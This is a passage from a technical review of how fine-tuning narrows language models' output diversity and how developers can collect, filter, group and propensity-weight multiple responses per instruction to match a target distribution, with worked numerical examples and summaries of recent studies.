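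Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap must close as the model approaches the target:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the forward KL divergence, which supervised fine-tuning reduces. The proof treats a collision as an event involving a pair of samples. An event's probabilities under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of KL divergence. For the model in the second row, the bound is 0.72 and the actual gap is 0.435.

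The guarantee is weak for long responses because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A bound above 1 is uninformative, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, and a 200-token response reaches that point with an average divergence of only 0.005 per token. Also, $R=1$ does not mean that the frequencies are right. A model that gives A 20%, B 30% and C 50% has the same collision probability as the target but a total variation distance of 0.3 from it.

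### More data from the target population

The researchers measured the three terms directly by training 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities, using 100 runs at each of 100 dataset sizes per language. In one language, the models started from random weights and spread their probability too widely. They still spread it too widely after training on the smallest datasets, but became too narrow at most larger sizes. In the other language, the models started with their probability concentrated on a few common tokens. With 500 training sequences, their average $R$ was 4.53, and the variance term was larger than the whole gap, partly offset by a negative alignment term. Variance and squared bias accounted for most of the narrowing in both languages.

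The next experiment used human answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen3.5. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and they compared the model's answer probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group.

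Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. Fine-tuning it on small datasets made it worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey from 0.99 to 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The General Social Survey has 376 questions, so 3,000 examples is only about eight answers per question, and the models must have pooled information across questions and groups.

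The frequencies also improved. Training on all the data, 1.5 to 4.7 million answers per survey, reduced the median total variation distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The median ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.05 when the team compared the models with people whose answers had been kept out of training. This is good evidence that the usual loss can teach a model how often people give each answer. But the models chose from listed options, and training covered the same questions as the test.

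The last experiment tested longer outputs, using programs that people had submitted to coding contests. Two programs counted as similar if few edits would turn the structure of one into that of the other. The median ratios, measured on the same problems before and after fine-tuning, changed as follows.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
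| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |

All four moved closer to 1, some from above and some from below. The evidence for Qwen3.5-4B is weaker, because only 13.5% of its outputs were readable as Python programs before fine-tuning, and the comparison ignored the rest. Variety among programs also does not measure whether they solve the problem.

### Several answers in one response

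Responses can become more alike without losing information as a set if each one contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled five responses to each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice.

The similarity between responses, measured by shared words, rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The average length rose from 37 to 412 words on the controversial questions and from 149 to 552 on the open-ended ones. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether the chat responses covered the information in the base responses, and how helpful the base responses were. Base responses that contained information missing from the chat responses tended to be unhelpful. On controversial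 questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides.

For a contested question, such a response meets the Overton target. It works less well when someone asks for a story or a riddle, because one response cannot usefully combine several stories.

Lake and colleagues also found that the base model could imitate the chat model without further training. When its prompt included example answers and a summary of the chat model's response, the closest of its five attempts had an average similarity of 0.33 to that response on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 between two chat responses to the same question. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly selects from what the base model can already produce. However, the summary made imitation easier by revealing part of the response's content. The study also covered only English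 questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and relied heavily on GPT-4's judgements.

### Variety of claims over three years

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. This makes it possible to check whether newer chat models are more varied than older ones, which comparing a base model with its own chat version cannot show. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the claims they found. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, they reduced the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of what its model could produce.

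Variety rose over time in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Every model still scored below a modest baseline based on the claims in up to 40 Google results for each topic. Search averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. Giving models retrieved web pages increased variety, and smaller models were more varied than larger ones.

These results show that chat models need not have low variety, but they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. The score also includes variety from the 200 different requests, and it counts false claims along with true ones.

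### Words, meanings and errors

A model that always suggests going for a hike, but phrases it differently each time, can seem diverse to researchers who measure wording but not to those who measure whether the answers themselves differ.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. On story prompts, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that training increased diversity.

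They also measured variety among correct responses alone, to test how much of the loss came from removing mistakes. On IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the drop remained, compared with 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Lake and colleagues' explanation that training removes poor responses therefore accounts for much of the loss on MBPP but little of it on IFEval.

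### The choice of baseline

A base model may be an imperfect baseline for measuring lost spread, because its answers can vary more than people's do. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the standard deviation of models' answers with that of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the human spread. After the supervised stage of Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe, it had 0.59 times the human spread, and its accuracy had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. The fall from 1.22 to 1 corrected an excess, so only the fall from 1 to 0.59 was a loss of variety relative to the respondents.

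Ziaei then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B on survey answers, and accuracy rose by 14.5 points while the ratio of spreads fell from 0.73 to 0.68. This seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues, who brought models close to human variety by fine-tuning on the same survey. However, the experiments differ in three ways.

- **Decoding.** Ziaei's main results use greedy decoding. A model that has learned a 50/30/20 split perfectly would then answer A every time for a given person, so only differences between people add to the spread.
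- **Prompts.** Ziaei described each respondent's values in about 60 words, so most training prompts probably appeared with only one answer. Skobelev and colleagues described broad groups, and many people's answers shared the same prompt.
- **Questions.** Ziaei tested questions that were absent from the training data, while Skobelev and colleagues tested questions that were in it.

Greedy decoding cannot fully explain the narrow spread, because sampling at temperature 1 barely widened it for two models that Ziaei trained with DPO on survey answers. One of them changed only 3.7% of its answers. Ziaei did not run this test on the model with supervised survey training, so that model's narrow spread could still come largely from greedy decoding. The two studies support supervised fine-tuning as a way to learn the spread of answers to familiar questions, but leave open how well that spread carries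 over to new ones.

### The stage at which variety falls

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost at each stage of training. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning across all 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
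| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's supervised data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct training also started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint, which had lost 62%, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning brought the loss down to 38%. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that fine-tuning nine open models on varied samples of their own outputs made their responses more varied. So supervised fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it.

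The two Olmo 3 versions differ in tasks, formats and starting points as well as teachers, so the comparison does not prove that using only two teachers caused the larger loss. The comparison does help explain why Peeperkorn and colleagues found most of the loss at DPO. DPO has less variety left to remove when supervised fine-tuning has already removed most of it.

Before changing the objective, a developer can sample the base, supervised and final checkpoints at temperature 1 on a few dozen prompts and label each response by the answer it gives. If the supervised checkpoint is close to the target and the final one is too narrow, the preference data may be the cause, and a loss meant to prevent collapse during supervised fine-tuning is unlikely to help. If the supervised checkpoint is already too narrow, its training data are the first thing to examine. If the responses came from a single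 teacher, or the model trained on one answer per prompt for many epochs, collecting several independent answers to each prompt would be a better first remedy than a new loss.

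## Collecting and sampling several responses to one instruction

To collect several responses per prompt, a developer finds prompts with more than one good answer, obtains candidate responses, removes the invalid ones, groups those with the same meaning, and records where each one came from. Obtaining the candidates matters most, because filtering and grouping cannot add an answer that was never collected.

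### Finding prompts with several answers

One approach is to classify the prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) extracted about 26,000 open-ended queries from WildChat conversations and had people check that they were open-ended.

Another is to sample several answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, do this with a method they call Answer Divergence-Guided Selection. A model answers each prompt five times at temperature 1.4. A program turns each answer into a vector $v_k$ of length 1 by averaging the network's internal activations over the answer's tokens, so similar answers tend to point in similar directions. The dispersion of the $K$ answers is

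$$D=1-\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2$$

which is 0 when all the vectors coincide. A second quantity, $I$, is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. The score is $(1-\lambda)D+\lambda I$, and $\lambda=0.4$ worked best.

In the idealised case where different weekend suggestions have perpendicular vectors and repeated suggestions have identical ones, $D$ is 1 minus the collision probability. Four hikes and one museum then give $D=0.32$ and $I=0$, for a score of 0.19. Three hikes, one museum and one evening of cooking give $D=0.56$ and $I=0.36$, for a score of 0.48.

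The method is meant for general data selection. Li and colleagues used it to choose 10,000 training examples from pools of 52,000 to 100,000. With the smallest pool, Llama 3 8B averaged 50.9 on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding after training on the chosen examples, compared with 46.1 after training on a random 10,000 and 47.2 after training on the whole pool. These benchmarks don't measure coverage of valid answers. The method can give a high score to a maths problem that the model gets wrong in five different ways, and it gives the weekend prompt a low score if the model already suggests a hike every time. The score is therefore better for choosing which prompts a person should look at first than for identifying open-ended ones.

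### How many independent samples are enough

If an answer has a share $s$ of a model's outputs, the probability that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-s)^n$. For a share of 5%, that probability is 0.66 with 8 samples, 0.19 with 32, and just under 0.05 with 59. If two answers each have a 5% share, 59 samples include both about 90% of the time, and 72 samples are needed to include both 95% of the time.

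The number of samples needed to find a response depends on how often their source produces it. In the population, 20% of people would cook for friends (C), so asking 14 people gives a more than 95% chance of getting C at least once. If a model suggests C only once in a thousand responses, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. Rates this low are plausible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example of a model that returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target. If nine other digits shared the rest equally, a 95% chance of getting a particular one of them would take about 490 samples.

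### Sources of candidates

Independent human writers, picked at random, are the most direct source if the goal is to match how often a population gives each response. It is hard, though, to make sure that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a small crowdsourced pilot on three prompts in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a human baseline.

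Sampling repeatedly from one model takes little compute, and a temperature above 1 raises the share of rare answers. If each answer were a single token, a temperature of 2 would turn a 90/5/5 split among answers A, B and C into 68/16/16, and the chance of missing C in eight samples would fall from 0.66 to 0.25. But real answers contain many tokens, and a higher temperature makes an error more likely at each one. In *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), a model sampled at a higher temperature wrote malformed database queries that failed to run.

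Using several models helps when their common answers differ. Suppose one model gives answer C, cooking for friends, in 5% of its responses and another gives it in 30%. If we draw 16 samples from each, the probability that none of them is C is 0.0015, compared with 0.19 for 32 samples from the first model alone. If both models give C 5% of the time, mixing them doesn't improve the chance of collecting it.

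Different models often have the same most common answer. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the two-cluster description, but not that the responses were concentrated on a few metaphors. In their own sample of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and many other comparisons each appeared much less often. Of the 37 comparisons they found, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors.

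Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared 18 open models on 1,000 prompts from real users, with 50 answers per prompt. Their measure adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%, and splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6%. Picking the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have given 33.0%. The best single model, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, was one of the smallest. On the test prompts it produced 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was 3.0, compared with 3.7 for a model picked at random. The score can therefore be higher for many mediocre answers than for fewer good ones.

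In the same study, the best model scored 18.5% when each request asked for one answer, 19.7% when it asked for two, and 23.8% when it asked for every possible answer. When a model lists answers, each new one can depend on earlier ones, such as "go for a hike", whereas independent samples can't. However, answers requested one at a time had higher quality scores on average, and the scores fell as the list went on. A list also doesn't show how often each answer should be given, because hiking, visiting a museum and cooking appear once each whether their target probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% or all equal.

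Asking for originality is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked the model to avoid clichés. All five made the responses' vector representations more varied. But for the two rewordings where they also counted ideas, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change.

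### Community Alignment

The choice of candidates also limits what a model can learn from people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, one at each end of a scale of values and one in the middle. The fourth was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B.

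The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's preferences varied widely within every country.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales.

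That figure excludes the times people chose the default Llama response, which ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States, so the mismatch applies only to their other choices. When the researchers included the default, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but still covered both sides of the scale from traditional to secular-rational values.

With four independent samples per prompt, a set contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no consistent effect. The researchers then asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one output. This raised the rates to 60% and 53%, although the prompt did not mention either scale. They call the technique negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind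 of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test how this affects training, the team built three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same prompts but different candidate responses. A GPT-4o judge picked the candidate closest to a given value, and the team used these choices to steer two Llama models toward that value by four methods. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model and traditional values. Each figure is the rate at which the judge found the steered model's responses more traditional than the original model's, counting ties as half, so 50% means no change.

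| Method | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Candidates from 21 models did little better than candidates from one, so using more models was a poor substitute for variety within each set. The gains were smaller for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. For example, the larger model's score with supervised fine-tuning rose from 49.7% to 55.3%. Zhang and colleagues say the improvement holds for every method and value, but with ten survival-oriented examples in its prompt, the smaller model scored 42.8% with negatively correlated candidates and 49.4% with candidates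 from the 21 models.

The same judge chose the training responses and graded the results. It matched hand labels about 86% of the time on one scale and 78% on the other. Since it did both jobs in all three conditions, its errors probably do not explain such large gaps between them. The experiment shows that choices among near-identical candidates contain little information about values. For matching a target distribution, a greater limitation is that each run pushed a model toward one end of one scale, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn how often people prefer each answer.

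The team used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four candidate responses, and in the first turn of each conversation, one was Llama's default response. The team removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks. It also published subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education. All annotators needed some English.

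At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. For these prompts, a developer can roughly estimate how preferences split among the four candidates, but not how often people would have written each answer themselves.

### Generating a set before choosing a reply

Conversation is a natural test for set generation because almost any remark allows several good replies. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, took 500 everyday dialogues and had five models each write one reply per dialogue. They checked every reply by hand and edited any that were incoherent or not fluent.

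They used this data to compare ways of producing five replies from one model. Human judges counted how many of the five had different meanings. For Llama 2 7B, five independent samples contained 2.33 meanings on average. This rose to 4.58 when the prompt included the model's earlier replies and asked for a different one each time, and to 4.53 when the model was fine-tuned to write all five replies in one output. With each method, between 4.7 and 4.9 of the five replies fitted the conversation on average. The models were small and are now old. The temperature was also 0.7 throughout, which puts independent sampling at a disadvantage.

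In the second stage, a model trained on human preferences chose one reply from each set. Judges preferred the chosen reply to Llama 2 7B's ordinary reply in 74% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary reply in 8%. Choosing one reply suits a chatbot that has to give a single answer. A developer building training data should keep the whole set, because keeping only the top-scoring reply would again leave one response per instruction.

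### Choosing a varied subset from a large pool

A developer who has sampled hundreds of responses may want to keep only a few that differ from one another. PoolDPP, the method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, selects them in three steps.

1. Draw a pool of responses independently from the model, usually a few hundred.
2. Weight each response by its quality divided by the probability of drawing it. Quality here is the model's own probability for the response, raised to an adjustable power. The division stops a response from counting more just because the sampling settings favoured it.
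3. Choose a subset of fixed size, with a probability that rises with the members' weights and falls with their similarity.

The last step uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes similar items less likely to appear together. For a pair with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and similarity $c$, the probability of choosing it is proportional to $w_1w_2(1-c^2)$. Suppose the pool contains two wordings of "go for a hike", each with weight 4, and one museum visit with weight 1. The two hikes have similarity 0.95, and each has similarity 0.5 to the museum. The pair of hikes scores 1.56, and each hike-and-museum pair scores 3. The chosen pair includes the museum 79% of the time, compared with 33% if the method ignored similarity.

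The researchers tested PoolDPP on ambiguous requests for database queries. For example, "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that either the managers or the employees work there. When choosing three queries from a pool of 200, PoolDPP found more of the valid interpretations at a given level of accuracy than picking one query from each of three clusters. On school maths problems, it made the solutions more varied, while the chance that at least one of ten was correct stayed about the same (0.915, against 0.925 for ordinary sampling). A variant that always picks the most varied set it can find reduced the share of correct solutions from 0.68 to 0.50, so a training pipeline would also need to check answers.

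PoolDPP can only choose from responses the model has produced. On the database task, the pools contained at most 42% of the annotated interpretations on average, and PoolDPP recovered about half of those. Its definition of quality is also awkward, because it rates valid answers as poor if the model rarely gives them. Setting the power close to zero weakens this effect but also weakens the penalty on nonsense.

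### Removing invalid answers without removing unusual ones

Developers usually ask a person or a model to judge whether each candidate response is valid, but these judges can reject valid but uncommon responses.

A judge may compare each candidate with one reference answer. Li and colleagues point out that a candidate may differ from the reference only in format, tone or line of reasoning. A judge may also rely on a reward model, which can give a low score to an answer that suits only some people.

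Majority voting has the same problem, and adding judges makes it worse. If a third of people would accept an answer, it wins a majority among three random judges 26% of the time, and among five judges 21% of the time. With many judges, the answer almost never wins. Adding judges reduces random error, but the vote still measures whether most people accept the answer.

Differences in rejection rates distort the target distribution. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of responses that suggest a hike, 5% that suggest a museum visit and 40% that suggest an evening cooking for friends. A 50/30/20 split among these responses becomes 55/32/13 after filtering, and the change can't be detected from the filtered data alone.

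It would help to have judges name a specific fault, such as a false statement or a failure to follow the instruction, before they reject a response, so that they don't reject it just because they wouldn't choose it themselves. Developers can also compare rejection rates across kinds of answer and have a sample of the rejections reviewed by a second person, preferably from a group likely to give the rejected answer.

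### Grouping answers and keeping records

Grouping responses by meaning lets a developer count distinct answers rather than different wordings of the same answer. Liu and colleagues go through the responses in order and start a new group whenever a classifier finds no match for a response among those they have already kept. The classifier's labels match human labels 79% of the time on its own test set, so some groups will be wrong.

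A similarity threshold on vector representations is a weaker test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore merge many different answers. People should check the groups for a sample of prompts, especially the small groups, since one wrong merge can erase a rare answer.

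Duplicate responses should stay in the data after grouping. If 50 of 100 people answer that they would go hiking, that is evidence that half the population would. Among model samples, the same count shows how often the model suggests hiking under the settings used. Developers need that rate to correct for unequal sampling.

Each candidate's record should include its writer or model, the exact prompt, the temperature and, where available, the probability the model assigned to it. The developer should also record the number of samples drawn, including rejected ones, and the judges' decisions. If the model wrote several answers in one output, the record should include the answer's position and the answers before it, because a model that has just suggested a hike is more likely to suggest a museum next than a model that hasn't suggested anything yet.

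## Weighting responses by how likely they were to be collected

If a model suggests a hike in 80% of its samples, hikes will dominate any dataset built from those samples, even if people like museum visits just as much. Propensity weighting corrects for this by multiplying each response's loss by a weight that is larger when the response was less likely to enter the dataset.

### Where the weights come from

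Statisticians developed the method for surveys. Business surveys, for example, often sample large firms at a higher rate than small ones, so a plain average would give large firms too much influence. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, derive the correction. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the sample includes firm $i$. The firm's weight is $w_i$ if it is in the sample and 0 if it isn't, so over many possible samples its average weight is $\pi_iw_i+(1-\pi_i)\cdot 0=\pi_iw_i$. Each firm should count once on average, so $\pi_iw_i=1$ and $w_i=1/\pi_i$. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts as ten firms when it is sampled.

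The word "propensity" comes from causal inference. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability that someone receives a treatment, given their observed characteristics. Researchers know this probability in a randomised trial because they set it, but they usually have to estimate it in other studies. Similarly, developers who sample from their own model can measure how often it gives each answer, but if they download forum replies, they have to estimate how likely each reply was to be collected.

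### The weighted loss

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the propensity of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be its target probability. The weight is

$$w(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Responses enter the dataset with probability $\pi$, so the average weighted loss is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]=-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$$

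The propensity $\pi$ cancels, leaving the loss the developer would get by sampling directly from the target distribution. This loss is lowest when $p=q$. The propensity cancels only if $\pi$ is above zero for every response with a positive target probability and the developer uses the correct value of $\pi$.

For a fixed target, the propensity has to account for the chance that a response passes filtering as well as the chance that it is generated. If a model generates answer C 5% of the time and judges wrongly reject 40% of those responses, C enters the dataset with probability 0.03. A rejection rate that is the same for every answer doesn't change the relative weights, because it multiplies them all by the same constant.

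Every token in a response gets that response's weight. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives a more general formula in which each token has its own weight. Some methods set these token weights from the model's confidence rather than from how developers collected the data.

When each prompt has only one recorded response, the weights matter only while the model combines what it learns from similar prompts. They stop mattering once it has memorised each pair, because the loss $-w\log p(y\mid x)$ is lowest at $p=1$ for any positive weight.

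### A thousand suggestions for the weekend

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate answers to the weekend prompt. Of these, 800 suggest a hike (A), 150 a museum visit (B) and 50 cooking for friends (C). People accept 60% of each, which leaves 480, 90 and 30. The table compares four sets of weights for these 600 responses.

| Weights for A, B, C | Total weight of A, B, C | Share of A, B, C | Effective sample size |
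|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (unweighted) | 480, 90, 30 | 80%, 15%, 5% | 600 |
| 1.25, 6.67, 20 (inverse propensity) | 600, 600, 600 | 33.3% each | 193 |
| 1.25, 5, 5 (the same, clipped at 5) | 600, 450, 150 | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 384 |
| 0.625, 2, 4 (for a 50/30/20 target) | 300, 180, 120 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 350 |

The inverse weights are 1/0.8, 1/0.15 and 1/0.05. They restore equal thirds, but at a cost in precision. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give an estimate with the same amount of noise:

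$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1800^2}{480(1.25)^2+90(6.67)^2+30(20)^2}\approx 193$$

The 30 C responses contribute 12,000 of the 16,750 in the denominator. These 30 texts now provide a third of the training signal, so any peculiarities they share will affect how the model describes an evening of cooking.

Clipping caps every weight, here at 5. This doubles the effective sample size but reduces C's share from a third to 12.5%. The clipped shares resemble the 50/30/20 target only because of the numbers in this example. A developer who wants 50/30/20 should divide those target probabilities by the propensities, which gives weights of 0.5/0.8, 0.3/0.15 and 0.2/0.05. These weights are less extreme because the target is closer to what the model already produces.

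The inverse weights give equal thirds only because people accept all three answers at the same rate. If they accepted 30% of the C responses instead of 60%, the total weights would be 600, 600 and 300, and the shares would be 40%, 40% and 20%. Dividing by the generation probability alone therefore makes each answer's target share proportional to its approval rate. To get equal thirds regardless of approval rates, the developer has to divide by each answer's share of the accepted responses. Neither calculation measures how often people would suggest these activities themselves.

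### Four estimators

The plain estimator adds up the weighted losses and divides by the number of responses $n$:

$$\hat L_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on response $i$. If the propensities are correct, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible datasets is right, though the estimate from any single dataset may be far off. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same approach to estimate how a new language model would perform from people's reactions to an old one. This approach doesn't require a model of what people like, but its variance can be high when the two language models behave differently.

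The self-normalised estimator, also called the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat L_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If 36 C responses happen to survive instead of 30, the total inverse weight rises from 1,800 to 1,920. This increases the overall loss under the plain estimator. The self-normalised estimator removes the change in scale, but C's share of the weight still rises to 37.5%. According to *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), the self-normalised estimator is slightly biased but tends to be more accurate when the weights vary more than the outcomes.

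The bias can be severe if training code normalises the weights separately for each prompt. With one response per prompt, the normalised weight is always $w/w=1$, so the weighting has no effect. With two responses per prompt drawn from the 80/15/5 split, C gets only 9% of the weight on average, although the weights are meant to give it a third. Normalising over a large batch of prompts avoids most of this bias.

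The clipped estimator replaces $w_i$ with $\min(w_i,M)$ for some limit $M$. This reduces variance, but it also moves the result back toward the collected distribution by taking weight from the rare answers that the method was supposed to help. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) stabilises its estimates another way. It learns one score adjustment per vocabulary token from inverse-propensity estimates, and adds a constant to each estimate before taking the logarithm, which pulls tokens with little evidence toward a common baseline.

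A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. It is most useful for estimating something the developer can't observe for every response, such as approval. If $m(y)$ is the predicted approval of answer $y$ and $r_i$ is the recorded approval of response $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\sum_y q(y)\,m(y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\big[r_i-m(y_i)\big]$$

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people would accept answers from a model that gives A, B and C equally often. The true figure is 60%. A poor prediction model puts approval at 70% for A, 60% for B and 30% for C, which averages 53.3%. The weighted prediction errors in the 1,000 candidates raise the estimate by 6.7 points to 60%. If the predictions are right but the developer believes that C's propensity is 0.10 when it is 0.05, the plain estimator gives 50%. The doubly robust estimator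 still gives 60%, because the prediction errors average zero for each answer and the wrong weights don't change that. If both mistakes occur together, the doubly robust estimate is 55%.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes the weighted term as a correction for bias in the outcome model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to preference training. Its method converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy, which serves as the propensity, is correct.

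Improving how responses are collected can help more than improving the estimator. If the developer obtained 200 accepted responses of each kind, a target with equal shares would give every response the same weight, and the effective sample size would be 600. But sampling every possible answer equally is not always best. In a simulation in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the target concentrated on the ten best actions, and uniform sampling often gave estimates near 0 or 1 with 1,000 records. Collecting data more relevant to those actions reduced the error substantially. For instruction data, this suggests spending the budget on rare answers that the target includes.

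### Answers missing from the data

If no C response enters the dataset, C's total weight is zero however the responses are weighted. Self-normalised inverse weights would give 50% to A and 50% to B, and the total variation distance from equal thirds would be 0.33. The effective sample size might still be high, because it describes only the responses that are present. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about systems that combine several specialised models, where reweighting the components cannot recover a perspective that all of them lack. Survey statisticians face this problem when their list of households or firms leaves some out, and Montaquila and Kalton note that correcting for it requires outside information.

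A very small propensity causes nearly as much trouble as a propensity of zero. If a model produces C once in a thousand responses, a pool of 1,000 contains no C 37% of the time. When exactly one C appears, its weight for an equal target is 333, so that one response has about a third of the total weight. The plain estimator is still unbiased because pools with no C and pools with too much C balance out on average, but a developer who trains on a single pool doesn't benefit from that averaging.

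### Many wordings with one meaning

The probability a language model assigns to a response is the probability of one exact wording, so it can't serve as the propensity of the suggestion that the response makes. Suppose the model has 1,000 equally likely ways to suggest a hike and ten each to suggest a museum visit and an evening of cooking. One wording of the hike then has a probability of 0.0008, one of the museum visit 0.015 and one of the cooking 0.005. The inverse weights are 1,250, 67 and 200. These weights give each wording an equal share, which makes the original imbalance worse: after weighting, hikes make up 98% of the 600 accepted responses.

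The remedy is to weight by meaning. Let $g$ be the group of responses that suggest the same activity. If the developer is happy with how the model words each suggestion, the target probability of a response is $q(g)\,\pi(y\mid g)$ and its propensity is $\pi(g)\,\pi(y\mid g)$. The wording term cancels:

$$w(y)=\frac{q(g)\,\pi(y\mid g)}{\pi(g)\,\pi(y\mid g)}=\frac{q(g)}{\pi(g)}$$

The counts of grouped samples provide an estimate of $\pi(g)$.

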